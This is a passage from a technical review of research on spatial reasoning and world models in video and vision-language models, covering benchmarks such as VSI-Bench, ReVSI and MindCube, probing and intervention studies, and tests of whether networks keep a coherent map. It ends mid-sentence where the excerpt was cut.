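The main difficulty therefore differs between FlipTest and *DominoBench*. For a box on a table, one length decides the outcome, and a model that measures it accurately is almost always right. In a chain of three to five events, an exact description of the starting state is not enough, because the model has to work out how fast and how far each object moves before it can compare anything with a threshold. The models usually did not do this unprompted. Without the calculation, four Claude models gave the same answer to both pictures in 50 to 69% of pairs, compared with 22 to 24% with it.

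## Do models represent where things are?

A single picture can show a box overhanging a table, but not the layout of a home, because a camera captures only part of the home at a time. To represent what is behind the sofa, a system has to combine views from different places.

Suppose someone films a kitchen from the doorway. The stove is four metres straight ahead, and the table is two metres ahead and one metre to the left. The person then walks in and films the rest of the room. A user asks a video-language model, "If I stand at the stove and face the door, is the table on my left or my right?" The table is on the right, because the user would be facing the opposite way from the camera in the opening shot.

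A model could record where the table appears in the picture, which is to the left of the stove in the opening frame. This record contains no depth and changes with every frame. A model that relied on it would answer "left".

Alternatively, a model could use an egocentric representation, which records where the table is relative to the viewer, such as two metres ahead and one metre to the left. This includes depth, but it goes out of date whenever the camera moves, so the model has to keep updating the position of every object, including those out of view. Reading the answer directly from the doorway view again gives "left". To get "right", the model has to work out how the room looks from the stove.

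An allocentric representation is a layout fixed to the room, like a floor plan, so it stays the same as the camera moves. Put the doorway at D = (2, 0), the stove at S = (2, 4) and the table at T = (1, 2), in metres. Someone at the stove faces in the direction d = D − S = (0, −4), and the table lies in the direction t = T − S = (−1, −2). The table is on the left if

d₁t₂ − d₂t₁

is positive and on the right if it is negative. Here it is 0 × (−2) − (−4) × (−1) = −4, so the answer is "right". The same sum works with egocentric positions, provided that all three are relative to the same viewpoint.

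### VSI-Bench and the map-drawing experiment

The best-known test of this ability is VSI-Bench, which Yang, Yang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Thinking in Space*. It has over 5,000 questions about 288 videos of homes, offices, laboratories and factories. The videos come from datasets of rooms that researchers had also scanned in 3D, and most of the answers come from the scans. The eight tasks include counting objects, estimating distances, planning routes and answering questions like the one about the stove.

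Numerical answers earn partial credit. The score is the share of ten error limits, from 50% down to 5%, that are higher than the answer's relative error |ŷ − y| / y, where ŷ is the estimate and y is the true value. If the true distance is 4 metres and the model estimates 3, the relative error is 25%. Five of the ten limits are above 25%, so the answer scores 50%.

On a sample of 400 questions, people averaged 79%. They scored 94 to 100% on counting, direction, routes, relative distance and order of appearance, but only 46 to 60% on estimates of size and distance. The best model in 2024, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 45.4% on the full test, and always giving the most common answer scored 34.0%.

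Gemini's explanations of its answers suggest that it confused the camera's viewpoint with that of the person walking the route. In one video, the camera panned right from the edge of a bed to a window. When asked about a route from the door to the bed, Gemini said the walker would turn right to face the window, as the camera did, but someone arriving from the door would have to turn left.

Yang and colleagues also asked Gemini to watch each video and place the centres of the objects on a 10-by-10 grid. They compared the distance between each pair of objects on the grid with the true distance, and counted it as correct if it was off by no more than one square. Gemini got 64% of the distances between neighbouring objects right, but a much smaller share of those between objects farther apart. They concluded that Gemini forms a series of local world models instead of one global model.

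The experiment doesn't quite show this, because the one-square allowance permits a larger relative error when objects are close together. Suppose a model draws the whole room 20% too small. Two objects that should be 2 squares apart end up 1.6 apart, which counts as right, but two that should be 8 apart end up 6.4 apart, which counts as wrong. A single consistent map at the wrong scale would therefore also do worse at long distances. The model's network may also contain more than the model can express in a map drawn on request.

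A map helped Gemini with some questions. When asked which of several objects was nearest to another, it scored 46% without a map, 56% after drawing its own, and 66% with the true map on the same grid. A true map on a finer, 20-by-20 grid raised the score to 78%. Errors in the model's own maps therefore explain some of its wrong answers, but it also made mistakes when reading a correct map.

VSI-Bench scores have risen since 2024. *SpatialMind* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, November 2026) reported that Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 56.5% and GPT-5.6 Luna 52.2%, though neither is its developer's strongest model. Small models trained specifically on spatial questions did better. The larger version of Zhao and colleagues' own system scored 72.3%, not far below the human average. However, much of this training uses questions made in the same way as the test's, and Brown and colleagues showed that VSI-Bench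 has shortcuts that don't require the video.

### What ReVSI found wrong

*ReVSI* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, April 2026) checked VSI-Bench's answers and found that some were wrong because the annotators had worked from imperfect 3D reconstructions instead of the videos. The labels omitted objects that are clearly visible in the videos, gave some doors physically implausible heights, and got the areas of some rooms wrong.

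The other fault is that the answers assume the viewer sees the whole video, often thousands of frames, but many models receive only 16 to 64. If a room has four chairs and the sampled frames show three, a model that counts correctly is marked wrong. If the frames show no chairs, nobody could answer. The problem was worst below 32 frames.

Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the test. They relabelled 381 scenes by hand, checking the scans against the videos, and wrote new questions. They prepared separate answers to each question for viewers who see 16 frames, 32 frames, 64 frames or the whole video. They dropped the task about order of appearance, which tests memory for time more than space. They also removed distances under one metre, which a model can often judge from a single frame, and objects such as toilets that are nearly always the same size.

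The table shows average scores on both tests. VST, Cambrian-S, VLM3R and SpaceR are specialised models, and the others are general ones.

| Model | VSI-Bench (%) | ReVSI (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 49.2 | 50.9 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 60.8 | 54.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 61.8 | 53.3 |
| VLM3R-7B | 60.9 | 50.1 |
| Cambrian-S-7B | 67.5 | 49.1 |
| VST-7B | 65.2 | 46.4 |
| SpaceR-7B | 43.5 | 30.5 |
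| Most common answer | 34.0 | 31.4 |

Cambrian-S had the highest score on VSI-Bench, but on ReVSI it fell below GPT-5.2, which it had beaten by 18 points. The dropped task explains little of this, since Cambrian-S would have averaged 65.7% on VSI-Bench without it. The commercial models held their scores or improved, so the new questions are not harder for every model.

Specialised training still helped some models. VST-7B beat its base model by 13.8 points on ReVSI, compared with 32.6 on VSI-Bench. But SpaceR-7B scored 3.4 points below its base model, and slightly below what always giving the most common answer would score. Zhang and colleagues suggest that specialised models learned errors from training data made in the same way as VSI-Bench, and that this data rewarded giving typical answers over looking at the video.

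The change is clearest on questions like the one about the stove. Cambrian-S fell from 76.2% to 48.5%, and Qwen3-VL-32B fell from 59.1% to 34.0%, close to the 31.9% from always giving the most common answer. Gemini 3 Pro had the best score in the comparison, at 56.0%.

To test whether models use the video at all, Zhang and colleagues took the counting questions and removed every frame that showed the object, so that the correct count was zero. People answered zero every time, GPT-5.2 in 74.0% of cases and Gemini 3 Pro in 62.3%. The specialised models did so in at most 8.1% of cases, and most of them also counted objects in entirely black videos. This may be partly because their training questions never had zero as an answer, but it also shows that their counts don't depend on the video as they should.

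### Reconstructing a space from a few views

ReVSI's videos show most of each room. *Spatial Mental Modeling from Limited Views* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, June 2025) tested what models can infer about parts of a scene that a given view does not show. Its benchmark, MindCube, has 21,154 questions about 976 groups of still pictures, taken from different positions or in different directions. A typical question asks what is behind a plant in one picture, when only another picture shows the objects there.

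The pictures in a group follow one of three patterns. In the "rotation" groups, the camera turns on the spot. In the "around" groups, it moves around the objects, so objects that are side by side in one picture are one behind the other in the next. In the "among" groups, each picture shows the same central object in front of a different neighbour, and the model has to combine the pictures to work out how the neighbours are arranged.

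None of the 17 models scored above 48% overall, where random guessing gives 32%. GPT-5 scored 93.3% on "rotation" but only 41.6% on "around" and 34.2% on "among". Gemini 2.5 Pro showed the same pattern, scoring 85.5%, 38.4% and 26.0%. In "rotation", the camera only turns, so a model only needs to know the direction of each object from one spot. In the other groups, the camera moves to different positions, so a model has to relate separate viewpoints. The two models could work out where objects were from a single viewpoint but usually failed to combine several viewpoints into one layout.

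Wang and colleagues then tried to help a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, with a written map that lists where each object is. The table shows the model's accuracy on 1,050 questions.

| What the model received and did | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Pictures, then a direct answer | 37.8 |
| Pictures plus one in-between view, then a direct answer | 37.9 |
| The true map in place of the pictures, then a direct answer | 32.0 |
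| The true map in place of the pictures, then reasoning | 41.4 |
| Pictures, then its own map and reasoning | 41.3 |
| Trained on questions and answers only | 52.7 |
| Trained to draw a map, then answer | 54.3 |
| Trained to draw a map, then reason | 57.8 |
| The same, then trained with rewards for correct answers | 61.3 |

The drop from 37.8% to 32.0% is surprising, since the true map contains the layout that the model needed to infer. The result shows that this model could not answer from a correct layout without reasoning about it first. Because the map replaced the pictures in this test, the result does not show that a map harms a model that can also see the scene.

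Training on questions and answers alone, with no map, accounts for 14.9 of the 23.5 points of improvement, although Wang and colleagues credit the final accuracy of 61.3% to combining a map with reasoning. More accurate maps also didn't lead to better answers. The model trained only to draw maps got every relation between objects right in 45.5% of its maps, compared with 35.3% for the model that also learned to reason, yet the second model answered more questions correctly. When the training maps always listed objects in the same spatial order, the map-only model got 89.1% of its maps fully right but answered only 54.4% of the questions correctly.

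The best general models have since improved on MindCube. Zhao and colleagues report 71.6% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 56.4% for GPT-5.6 Luna. They also report that SpatialStack-5B, an open specialised model, scored 94.5% when its training data included MindCube questions and 41.5% with its original training data. A model can therefore score above 90% on this test by training on its particular kinds of question.

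### Learning the camera's position

A model that knows where the camera was for each frame can place what it sees in a common layout. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Cambrian-P*, used this as a training signal. They started from Cambrian-S and added one extra token after each frame's visual tokens. From that token, a small additional network has to estimate the camera's pose, which means its position and orientation relative to the first frame. The training loss is

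L = L_text + 0.2 × L_pose,

where L_text is the usual loss for predicting the words of the answer. For a video with N frames,

L_pose = (1/N) Σ ( w_T ‖t̂ᵢ − tᵢ‖₁ / d̄ + w_R ‖q̂ᵢ − qᵢ‖₁ + w_F ‖f̂ᵢ − fᵢ‖₁ ).

Here t is the camera's position, q its rotation and f the width and height of its view. A hat marks an estimate, and the w's are fixed weights. The average distance the camera moves between frames, d̄, keeps long walks from dominating the loss. If training always used the same frames of each video, the network could memorise the poses, so some training examples use randomly chosen frames and no question.

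With 32 frames per video, training on pose raised the score on VSI-Bench from 67.3% to 72.0%. With 128 frames the gain was smaller, from 71.2% to 73.7%. Training the network to estimate depth instead gave a score of at most 70.6% with 32 frames. Yang, Zhao and colleagues explain that depth describes each frame separately, while pose relates the frames to one another.

The gains were larger for questions about distant objects, where performance was weak in the 2024 map-drawing experiment. The model did not need pose estimates when answering, since it scored 72.0% with or without the extra tokens. Training with pose must therefore have changed how the network processes ordinary frames.

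That result is what one would expect if the network had learned something like a fixed layout, but the effect shrinks on better tests. On ReVSI, pose training raised the average only from 50.1% to 52.0%. Route planning improved by 7.8 points, while questions like the one about the stove hardly changed (48.3% to 48.7%). On MindCube, the score rose from 34.3% to 38.4%, which is not far above guessing. Yang, Zhao and colleagues attribute the small gain on ReVSI partly to the lack of answers for 128 frames and partly to training data that match VSI-Bench better.

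### Giving the model a map

Gwak, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Cog3DMap*, build the layout outside the language model and pass it in. Their system processes the frames one at a time:

1. A separate, pre-trained network estimates where each patch of the frame lies in three-dimensional space, using the map built so far.
2. The model's own visual encoder describes what the patch looks like.
3. If the patch lies close to a point already on the map, the new information replaces the old. Otherwise the system adds a new point.
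4. After the last frame, the language model receives the points on the map, with their appearance and geometry, instead of the frames.

Each place appears once in Cog3DMap's map, however many frames show it. On long robot videos, this cut the number of visual tokens by 90.2% with almost no loss in accuracy. On VSI-Bench, Cog3DMap scored 65.1%, compared with 61.2% for VST-7B, though the two systems differ in their training data as well as in the map.

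A cleaner comparison uses the same language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, to describe objects at given positions in scanned rooms. The descriptions are scored with CIDEr, which measures how closely they match descriptions that people wrote. The score was 79.4 with the map and 59.5 when the model received geometric information attached to every frame without merging. A single map therefore seems to help the model more than separate geometry for each frame.

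When two objects pass through the same place, the map's information about the second overwrites its information about the first. Cups in a shell game constantly pass through the same places, so a model needs more than a good map of the room to follow a hidden ball.

Zhao and colleagues ran a control that separates the effect of geometric features from the effect of training in such systems. Their five-billion-parameter model adds features from a frozen 3D reconstruction network to the language model Qwen3.5-4B, and it scored 71.5% on VSI-Bench. Qwen3.5-4B scored 50.1% as released and 66.5% after training on the same training questions without geometric features. About three-quarters of the improvement came from training on those questions.

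### When a model improves only with the geometry in hand

If a model fails on a video but succeeds when it also receives the true positions of the objects, it can use a layout but did not get one from the video. If it still fails, the problem is how it uses the positions. To separate these cases, Sun, Xiao and colleagues (October 2026), in *From Reasoning Failures to Composable Video Spatial Intelligence*, tested Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking on 823 questions from ReVSI. They gave it the video alone, the video with positions that other programs had estimated from it, or the video with the true positions. In a further version, fixed geometric routines made calculations from the true positions and passed the results to the model. The table shows scores in per cent.

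| Task | Video only | Estimated positions | True positions | True positions and fixed routines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 58.2 | 46.2 | 93.1 | 94.8 |
| Distance between two objects | 54.5 | 48.1 | 58.4 | 100.0 |
| Which object is nearest or farthest | 53.2 | 56.8 | 91.0 | 86.5 |
| Left, right or behind | 35.9 | 39.6 | 52.8 | 100.0 |
| Planning a route | 36.8 | 38.6 | 29.8 | 49.1 |
| Average of all seven tasks | 55.9 | 50.0 | 76.2 | 92.3 |

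The counting result fits the first case. The model can count listed objects but doesn't reliably identify, from the video, which views show the same chair. Its score on the distance question stayed low for a trivial reason. It usually measured the distance between the centres of two objects, but the question asked for the gap between their surfaces.

Questions like the one about the stove fit the second case. Even when given the true positions of everything in the room, the model was right only about half the time, often because it swapped left and right. A network could represent the room's layout perfectly and still wrongly answer "left" at the stove, so its failure on the video is weak evidence that it doesn't represent the layout.

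Improvement from supplied geometry is also weak evidence that a model has a layout of its own, because it shows how well the model uses a layout it is given. In the two columns with true positions, the prompt contains a layout that came from people who labelled the scans. Cog3DMap gets its layout from the video, but a separate network works out the positions, much as the physics engine did in Zeng and colleagues' system.

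Cambrian-P is better evidence about the model itself, because the network improved with only ordinary frames as input. But the higher score doesn't establish that the model represents a fixed layout, since pose training could also have made it better at comparing neighbouring frames. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter could film the same kitchen along two different paths and ask the question about the stove after each. A model with a layout fixed to the room should give the same answer both times.

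## When information inside a model counts as a world model

Filming one kitchen along two paths tests a model from the outside. Researchers can also look inside the network, for the room's layout or any other fact about the scene. What they find there can support claims of very different strength. Take the 20-centimetre box at the edge of a table:

1. A probe can read from the network's activations how far the box sticks out.
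2. If an experimenter changes the activations so that the probe reads 11 centimetres instead of 9, the model's prediction changes from "stays" to "falls".
3. The same overhang lies behind everything the model does with the scene, including tasks it did not train on. If it predicts a fall, it also places the middle of the box past the edge.

A fact inside a network can be readable, used to produce answers, or used consistently across tasks. A readable fact that the network does not use has no effect on its answers, and a fact used for only one task may be part of a narrow shortcut. Most studies of video networks have tested only whether facts are readable.

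### What a successful probe can show

The method became well known through a 2023 study in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the next move in Othello, a game in which two players place discs on an eight-by-eight board. The network, Othello-GPT, received only lists of moves, yet probes could read from its activations which player's disc lay on each square. When the researchers altered the activations so that a probe read one square differently, the network's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board.

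A linear probe computes its answer ŷ from the activations h with a matrix W and constants b:

ŷ = W h + b.

Training fits W and b to examples with known answers. But the probe can succeed for reasons that have little to do with the network. A large probe may memorise its training examples or compute the answer itself, and a fact may be so obvious in the input that any network would preserve it.

Control tasks, which John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced in 2019 for research on language, help check whether a probe is just memorising labels. They gave each word a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. If a probe learns random labels as well as real ones, its success on the real ones is weak evidence about the network. Punzo and colleagues applied the idea to video in their June 2026 comparison. They swapped the labels "plausible" and "implausible" at random within each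 pair of matched clips and retrained their strongest probe on V-JEPA's features. Accuracy on single clips fell from 97.3% to 50.6%, and accuracy on pairs from 95.0% to 10.1%. Random guessing would get 25% of pairs right. The retrained probe did worse because it gave both clips the same answer in about 81% of pairs, as the two accuracy figures together imply, and so got one clip wrong in each of those pairs.

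Random labels can't reveal a flaw in the clips, though. If altered clips contain a visible sign of the alteration, shuffling the labels breaks the link to that sign as well, so the probe fails whether it relied on the sign or on the physics. Detecting such signs requires other controls, such as repeating a single frame or shuffling the frame order.

Two more baselines test where the information comes from. One is an untrained network of the same design, such as the one in Fang's grid-world experiment. The other is a probe on the raw input. It matters because of a theorem about information: if a network computes h from an input x, then for any fact y,

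I(y; h) ≤ I(y; x),

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. No layer can contain more about the ball than the video does. A layer can only put the information into a form that a given probe finds easier to read.

### Physical plausibility inside video generators

*The Invisible Hand of Physics* (June 2026) bears on all these points. A video generator normally runs from noise to video, so it has no activations for a clip that somebody else filmed or rendered. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* describes how to obtain them by running the generator backwards. The method starts from a compressed clip x(1) and subtracts small steps of size h along the direction u that the network estimates:

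x(τ − h) = x(τ) − h · u(x(τ), τ).

The researchers turned each clip into noise over 100 steps and recorded the model's activations along the way. They then trained linear probes on these activations to classify each clip on its own as possible or impossible, using clips from IntPhys and InfLevel.

Averaged over layers and both collections, probes on the 1.3-billion-parameter version of the open generator Wan were right 81.3% of the time, compared with 71.4% for probes on V-JEPA 2-L, although V-JEPA's training method, feature prediction, is supposed to be the better way to learn physics. Probes on the compressed clips, before the generator had processed them, were at chance. The activations also contained the starting position and speed of a simulated ball. Running the generator backwards in 20 steps instead of 100 still rebuilt clips that looked right, but accuracy fell from 82% to 57%, so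 the signal appears only when the backward run closely follows the generator's own path.

The paper concludes that generators contain more physics than their videos show. The experiment is better evidence of what the generators contain than of what their videos show, because it did not measure how often these generators' own videos break physical laws. The evidence for such violations comes from tests such as FlipTest and GeoFlip. The ten-point lead over V-JEPA 2 is also less secure than it looks, because averaging over layers lowers the score of a network whose early layers carry little physical information, and the IntPhys clips contain rendering noise that Villar-Corrales and colleagues later found. On IntPhys 2, the generators and the encoders scored about the same.

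Another objection concerns the baseline for a probe. *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (Ghorbani, 2026) looks for hidden physical information in models that turn a sentence into a moving three-dimensional skeleton. These models remove noise step by step, as video generators do, and at each step they compute an estimate of the finished motion from their activations. The skeleton's joints are enough to work out whether it is balanced, whether it is off the ground and how fast it falls. So a probe on the activations should be compared with an equally flexible and equally well-tuned readout of the estimate.

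The usual comparison favoured the activations. A fifth of the way through the process, a linear probe on the best layer predicted the balance of the finished motion with an R² of 0.84, where R² is the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for. Balance calculated directly from the estimate scored 0.78, and a linear probe on the estimate scored 0.72. Ghorbani then tuned a flexible readout of each and measured

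gain = R²(estimate and layer) − R²(estimate alone).

The estimate alone now scored 0.889, the layer alone 0.863, and both together 0.889, so adding the layer to the estimate gained nothing. The method did detect a small artificial signal that Ghorbani had planted in the activations, so the lack of gain wasn't due to poor sensitivity. The one clear exception was how fast a jumping body falls, where the layer raised R² from 0.35 to 0.43 early on, but the gain was below 0.02 by 60% of the way through, as the estimate caught up.

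Ghorbani also re-examined the claim that compressed video contains no readable physics. Every linear readout of Wan's compressed IntPhys clips scored between 50 and 55% on matched pairs. But a linear probe picked out the impossible clip in 78% of pairs when Ghorbani divided each frame into a four-by-four grid and gave the probe the absolute size of the change in each cell between consecutive frames. The information was therefore in the input, but in a form that linear probes can't use directly.

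That undercuts the idea that the generator creates knowledge of physics that its input lacks, which the theorem already rules out. The generator may still be useful, though. Ghorbani's best readout was right on only 62% of single clips, and a network's later layers are limited readouts too, so they may be able to use a fact only once it is in an easier form. Nobody has yet established whether a video generator's activations hold more information than its own estimate of the finished video, and Ghorbani names this as the next test.

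### Why the best network depends on the probe

If a probe measures how easily information can be read from a network, the ranking of networks should depend on the probe. Punzo and colleagues tested this by training probes of different strength on the largest version of each network. Their linear probe receives the average of a layer's tokens, so it cannot compare one moment with another. Their attentive probe is a small transformer that processes the full set of tokens.

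Each scene in IntPhys 2 has two possible and two impossible clips. A scene counts as correct only if both possible clips score higher than both impossible ones, which happens by chance one time in six. The other test uses clips from Krojer and colleagues' minimal pairs. The table shows the score of each network's best layer, in per cent.

| Network | IntPhys 2, linear | IntPhys 2, attentive | Minimal pairs, linear | Minimal pairs, attentive |
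|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 48.4 | 64.7 | 47.5 | 95.0 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 38.6 | 66.0 | 47.9 | 94.4 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 36.6 | 58.8 | 43.2 | 92.5 |
| VideoMAE | 31.4 | 73.9 | 35.8 | 91.9 |
| VideoMAE-v2 | 51.0 | 58.8 | 36.0 | 89.9 |
| LTX-Video (a generator) | 49.7 | 48.4 | 50.2 | 83.0 |
| Guessing | 16.7 | 16.7 | 25.0 | 25.0 |

The generator ranks first on one test and second on the other with linear probes, but last on both with attentive probes. VideoMAE ranks last on both tests with linear probes, but first on IntPhys 2 with attentive probes. The generators' lead in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, which relied on linear probes, may therefore reflect how they arrange information more than how much they hold. Some of the differences on IntPhys 2 are also noise, because the test set used here has only 51 scenes and V-JEPA 2's score varied by about 12 points between training runs.

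Shuffling the frames affected the two tests differently. On minimal pairs, it cut V-JEPA's score from 95% to 72%, and showing one repeated frame cut it to about 11%. On IntPhys 2, shuffling made no difference to V-JEPA 2.1's score. Its probe must have picked up something that does not depend on the order of events, so it probably was not following objects through time.

### Changing the activations

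Joseph and colleagues did more than read information out of V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2, but they began by locating it. In the first third of the network, probes could barely distinguish possible from impossible IntPhys clips. Accuracy then jumped to between 85 and 95% within a few layers, peaked in the middle and declined towards the output. On simulated clips of a single rolling ball, probes could read speed and acceleration from the first layers, but direction of motion only from the one-third mark. A probe trained to read direction in one half of the picture failed on the other half before that point but worked on both after it, so the network's representation of direction no longer depended on where in the picture the motion occurred.

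They then blocked attention between nearby places, nearby moments or both in the layers around that mark, and trained probes on what remained. The direction column shows R², and the others show percentages.

| Blocked attention | Direction of motion | Possible or impossible | Recognising still images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 78.3 | 33.7 |
| Between nearby places | 0.93 | 62.2 | 33.5 |
| Between nearby moments | 0.83 | 51.9 | 30.3 |
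| Between tokens close in place or time, narrower range | 0.14 | 61.7 | 33.1 |

Joseph and colleagues conclude that both abilities rest on the same local attention, but their results could also mean that the two draw on different parts of it. Blocking nearby moments brought the plausibility score down to chance but left direction mostly readable, while the combined block made direction unreadable and left plausibility at 62%.

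To change the direction of motion itself, the researchers altered activations so that a ball rolling in any direction would appear to roll towards one target angle. They had to change the activations along 20 probes' directions at once to cut the average error from 83 degrees to 12. But they measured this error with another probe on the altered activations, not from V-JEPA 2's output. The experiment therefore shows that they could change the encoded direction, but not that the network uses it. A stricter test would pass the altered activations to V-JEPA 2's predictor and check whether it predicts that the ball will next roll in the new direction.

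The parts of a network where a fact is easiest to read may not be the parts that matter for its output. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* also describes adding noise to one layer at a time while Wan generated a video. Plausibility was easiest to read at layer 22 of 30, but noise did the most harm around layers 3 to 5. This is weak evidence about where the model computes physics in particular, because the paper again used a probe to measure the harm, and noise in an early layer disturbs every layer after it.

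Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CausalAlign*, tested the generated video itself. They looked for camera motion in the generator Wan2.2, keeping the prompt, the starting noise and the random seed fixed while they changed activations in one layer at one step. They blanked the activations, shuffled them in time, replaced them with those of a clip with a different camera path, or inserted those of a clip with a matching path. A separate program then estimated the camera's path from the finished video. Any change to a network can spoil its output, so they subtracted the harm that a random change of the same size does:

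effect = average of (path error after the change − path error after a random change).

Zhu and colleagues reversed the sign for inserted activations with a matching path, since these should reduce the error. Both the readability of camera motion and its effect on the video rose through the layers and then fell near the end. When they trained the generator further to retain camera motion in the layers where it faded, a measure of how badly the frames fit one three-dimensional scene fell by 22.6%.

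This is good evidence that the generator uses the information the probe reads. It doesn't show that the output changes as predicted, because the error measures only how far the camera strays from its original path. The camera could stray because it is following the other clip's path, which would show that this information controls it, or only because replacing the activations damaged something the network needs. The evidence is stronger for RecurrentVLM, Ye and colleagues' shell-game network. When it was given stored outputs from another game, its answers switched to the ball's position in that game.

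### A network with good directions and no map

An intervention shows that a network uses a record for one task. The record counts as a model of the world only if everything else the network does is consistent with it. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives a way to test this without looking at activations.

Researchers trained transformers on taxi rides in Manhattan, writing each trip as its start, its destination and a list of turns, such as "East, North, North". The transformers learned to predict the next turn almost perfectly. On new trips, between 96% and 99% of their routes were valid, and the network trained on shortest routes found the shortest one 97% of the time. A linear probe could read the taxi's current corner from that network's activations in 91% of cases, compared with 10% for an untrained network. By the usual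 standards, these results show that the network has a map of Manhattan.

Suppose two taxis leave the same corner for the same station. One drives a block east and then a block north, and the other drives a block north and then a block east. Both are now at the same corner with the same destination, so the same onward routes are open to them. A network with a map must accept the same continuations after either list of turns. If it accepts "East, East, North" for one taxi and rejects it for the other, its answers don't fit any single map. A second check uses two taxis at different corners. The network must accept some onward route for one that it rejects for the other.

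Vafa and colleagues counted a route as accepted if the network gave every turn in it a probability above 1%. The table shows their results as percentages. The last column comes from trips in which each turn had a 10% chance of being replaced by a random legal one.

| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Probe finds current corner | Same corner, same continuations | Different corners, differences found | Valid trips with detours |
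|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 3 | 10 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Shortest routes | 100 | 91 | 10 | 20 | 8 |
| Nearly shortest routes | 100 | 92 | 5 | 24 | 3 |
| Random wandering | 100 | 99 | 50 | 100 | 100 |

The network trained on shortest routes treated two taxis at the same corner alike only 10% of the time. Even the network that did best, trained on random wandering, had no coherent map. The street map that the researchers reconstructed from its routes contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers crossing above other streets. Mistakes in an otherwise sound map don't explain this, because when the researchers added random errors to correct routes at the network's own error rate, the resulting map stayed much closer to the real one.

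The detour test measures how a network performs on trips, which addresses the possible objection that a 1% threshold penalizes it for turns it would almost never take. With detours at a tenth of the turns, the shortest-route network reached its destination legally on 8% of trips. The network trained on random wandering, which had seen far more ways of arriving at each corner, handled every detour at this rate but still failed half of the same-corner tests.

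A model can even score well at predicting the next step without any record of state. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a grid with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which players drop discs until it is full. A program that picks a column at random doesn't track the discs, but its move is legal in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full. In ordinary video, a model can similarly score well without tracking by copying the last moment.

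Li and colleagues' Othello-GPT passed these tests when trained on randomly generated games but failed them when trained on championship games, although the two versions had scored about equally on the usual next-move and probe tests.

### Does the record carry over to a new task?

A network might keep a coherent record of the state of the world for the task it was trained on, but not use it for other tasks. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests this by teaching a trained network something new from a few examples. Many rules could fit those examples, so the rule the network learns shows which information it relies on. If it relies on the state of the world, it should give the same answer under the new rule for any two situations with the same state.

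Researchers simulated planets orbiting stars under Newton's laws and trained a transformer to predict the planets' positions, which it did with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force between a planet and its star, and searched for a formula that fit its answers. Newton's formula is F ∝ m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The search found a different formula for each sample of solar systems, and none was close to Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)). When the researchers gave a network the true masses, positions and speeds, the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

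Part of this failure may come from missing information. A planet far lighter than its star follows nearly the same orbit whatever its mass, so its mass is hard to infer from its positions, and the network with the true masses had an advantage. But missing information can't explain the whole failure, because three of the five formulas leave out the distance r, which can be determined from the positions.

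Vafa and colleagues invented rules that assign each Othello board 0 or 1 at random, then trained transformers on a few examples of each rule. When different games led to the same board, a transformer that had already learned to predict Othello moves gave them matching answers 70% of the time, no better than a transformer starting from scratch (71%). Many different boards allow the same next moves, and the trained networks tended to treat those boards as the same. When one network was trained to draw the board, its drawings often had the wrong discs but still allowed the right set of legal moves, so it had kept as much of the board as it needed to predict moves.

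Testing what a network learns from a few examples also tests the learning procedure. A network could represent the full board in a form that a short round of further training doesn't use, and Vafa and colleagues would count it as lacking a world model. The distinction may not matter much in practice, because networks that did better on this measure also learned new tasks about the board more easily.

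### Running these tests on video

It is unclear whether anyone has run either kind of test on a video network. Vafa and colleagues tried them on routes, games, orbits and seating puzzles, and they say the main limitation of their 2024 method is that it needs a finite list of states and fixed rules. A shell game has such a list, with three states, but a kitchen does not.

Suppose a ball starts under the left of three cups. In one clip the dealer swaps the left and middle cups twice, and in another the middle and right cups twice, so the ball ends on the left in both. An experimenter could then add the same swaps to the end of each clip and ask where the ball is. A model with a record of the ball's position should give the same answer for both clips, whatever the added swaps are, while a model that matches the look of the footage could give different answers.

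Such a test also distinguishes two kinds of failure that accuracy does not. A model that misses one swap but then updates its mistaken position correctly has a record with a wrong entry. If its answers don't follow from one another, the model has no single record. Partway through training, RecurrentVLM behaved like the first kind of model.

For new tasks, an experimenter could teach a model a made-up word with fifty clips of white cups on a wooden table, labeled "zup" if the ball is under the left cup and "not zup" otherwise, then test it on metal cups filmed from a higher camera. A network that represents the ball's position should apply "zup" correctly at once, while one that relies on appearance should label clips by their resemblance to the fifty examples. As in the orbit experiment, the result would mean little without two comparison networks, one given the ball's true position and one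 trained from scratch.

The existing evidence points away from a single shared record. Cohen and Mooney's small model could not transfer what it learned from written swaps to pictures. In V-JEPA 2, the dimensions that Joseph and colleagues' probes used for direction of motion and for telling possible from impossible clips overlapped by 7 to 13%, the amount expected by chance for two unrelated sets of that size. A physics engine would use direction of motion to judge whether a clip is possible. But the overlap may be low because the plausibility probe partly learned to detect the change in rendering noise in the original IntPhys clips. It would then share few dimensions with the direction probe however the network represents motion. Repeating the comparison on the repaired clips would settle this.

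## Does language draw on the model's record of the scene?

RecurrentVLM's answers depend on its record of the scene, since they changed when Ye and colleagues replaced the ball positions it had stored. But the researchers had trained the network to output the ball's position at every step. For models trained in the ordinary way, the best evidence concerns a simpler fact, whether one object is to the left or right of another.

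### How an object's position reaches its name

Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, traced this fact mainly through models that answer questions about still images. These models have the same design as video-language models.

Suppose a picture shows a dog to the left of a cat, and the question is "Is the dog to the left or right of the cat?" The first experiment, which Kang and colleagues call mirror swapping, has three steps:

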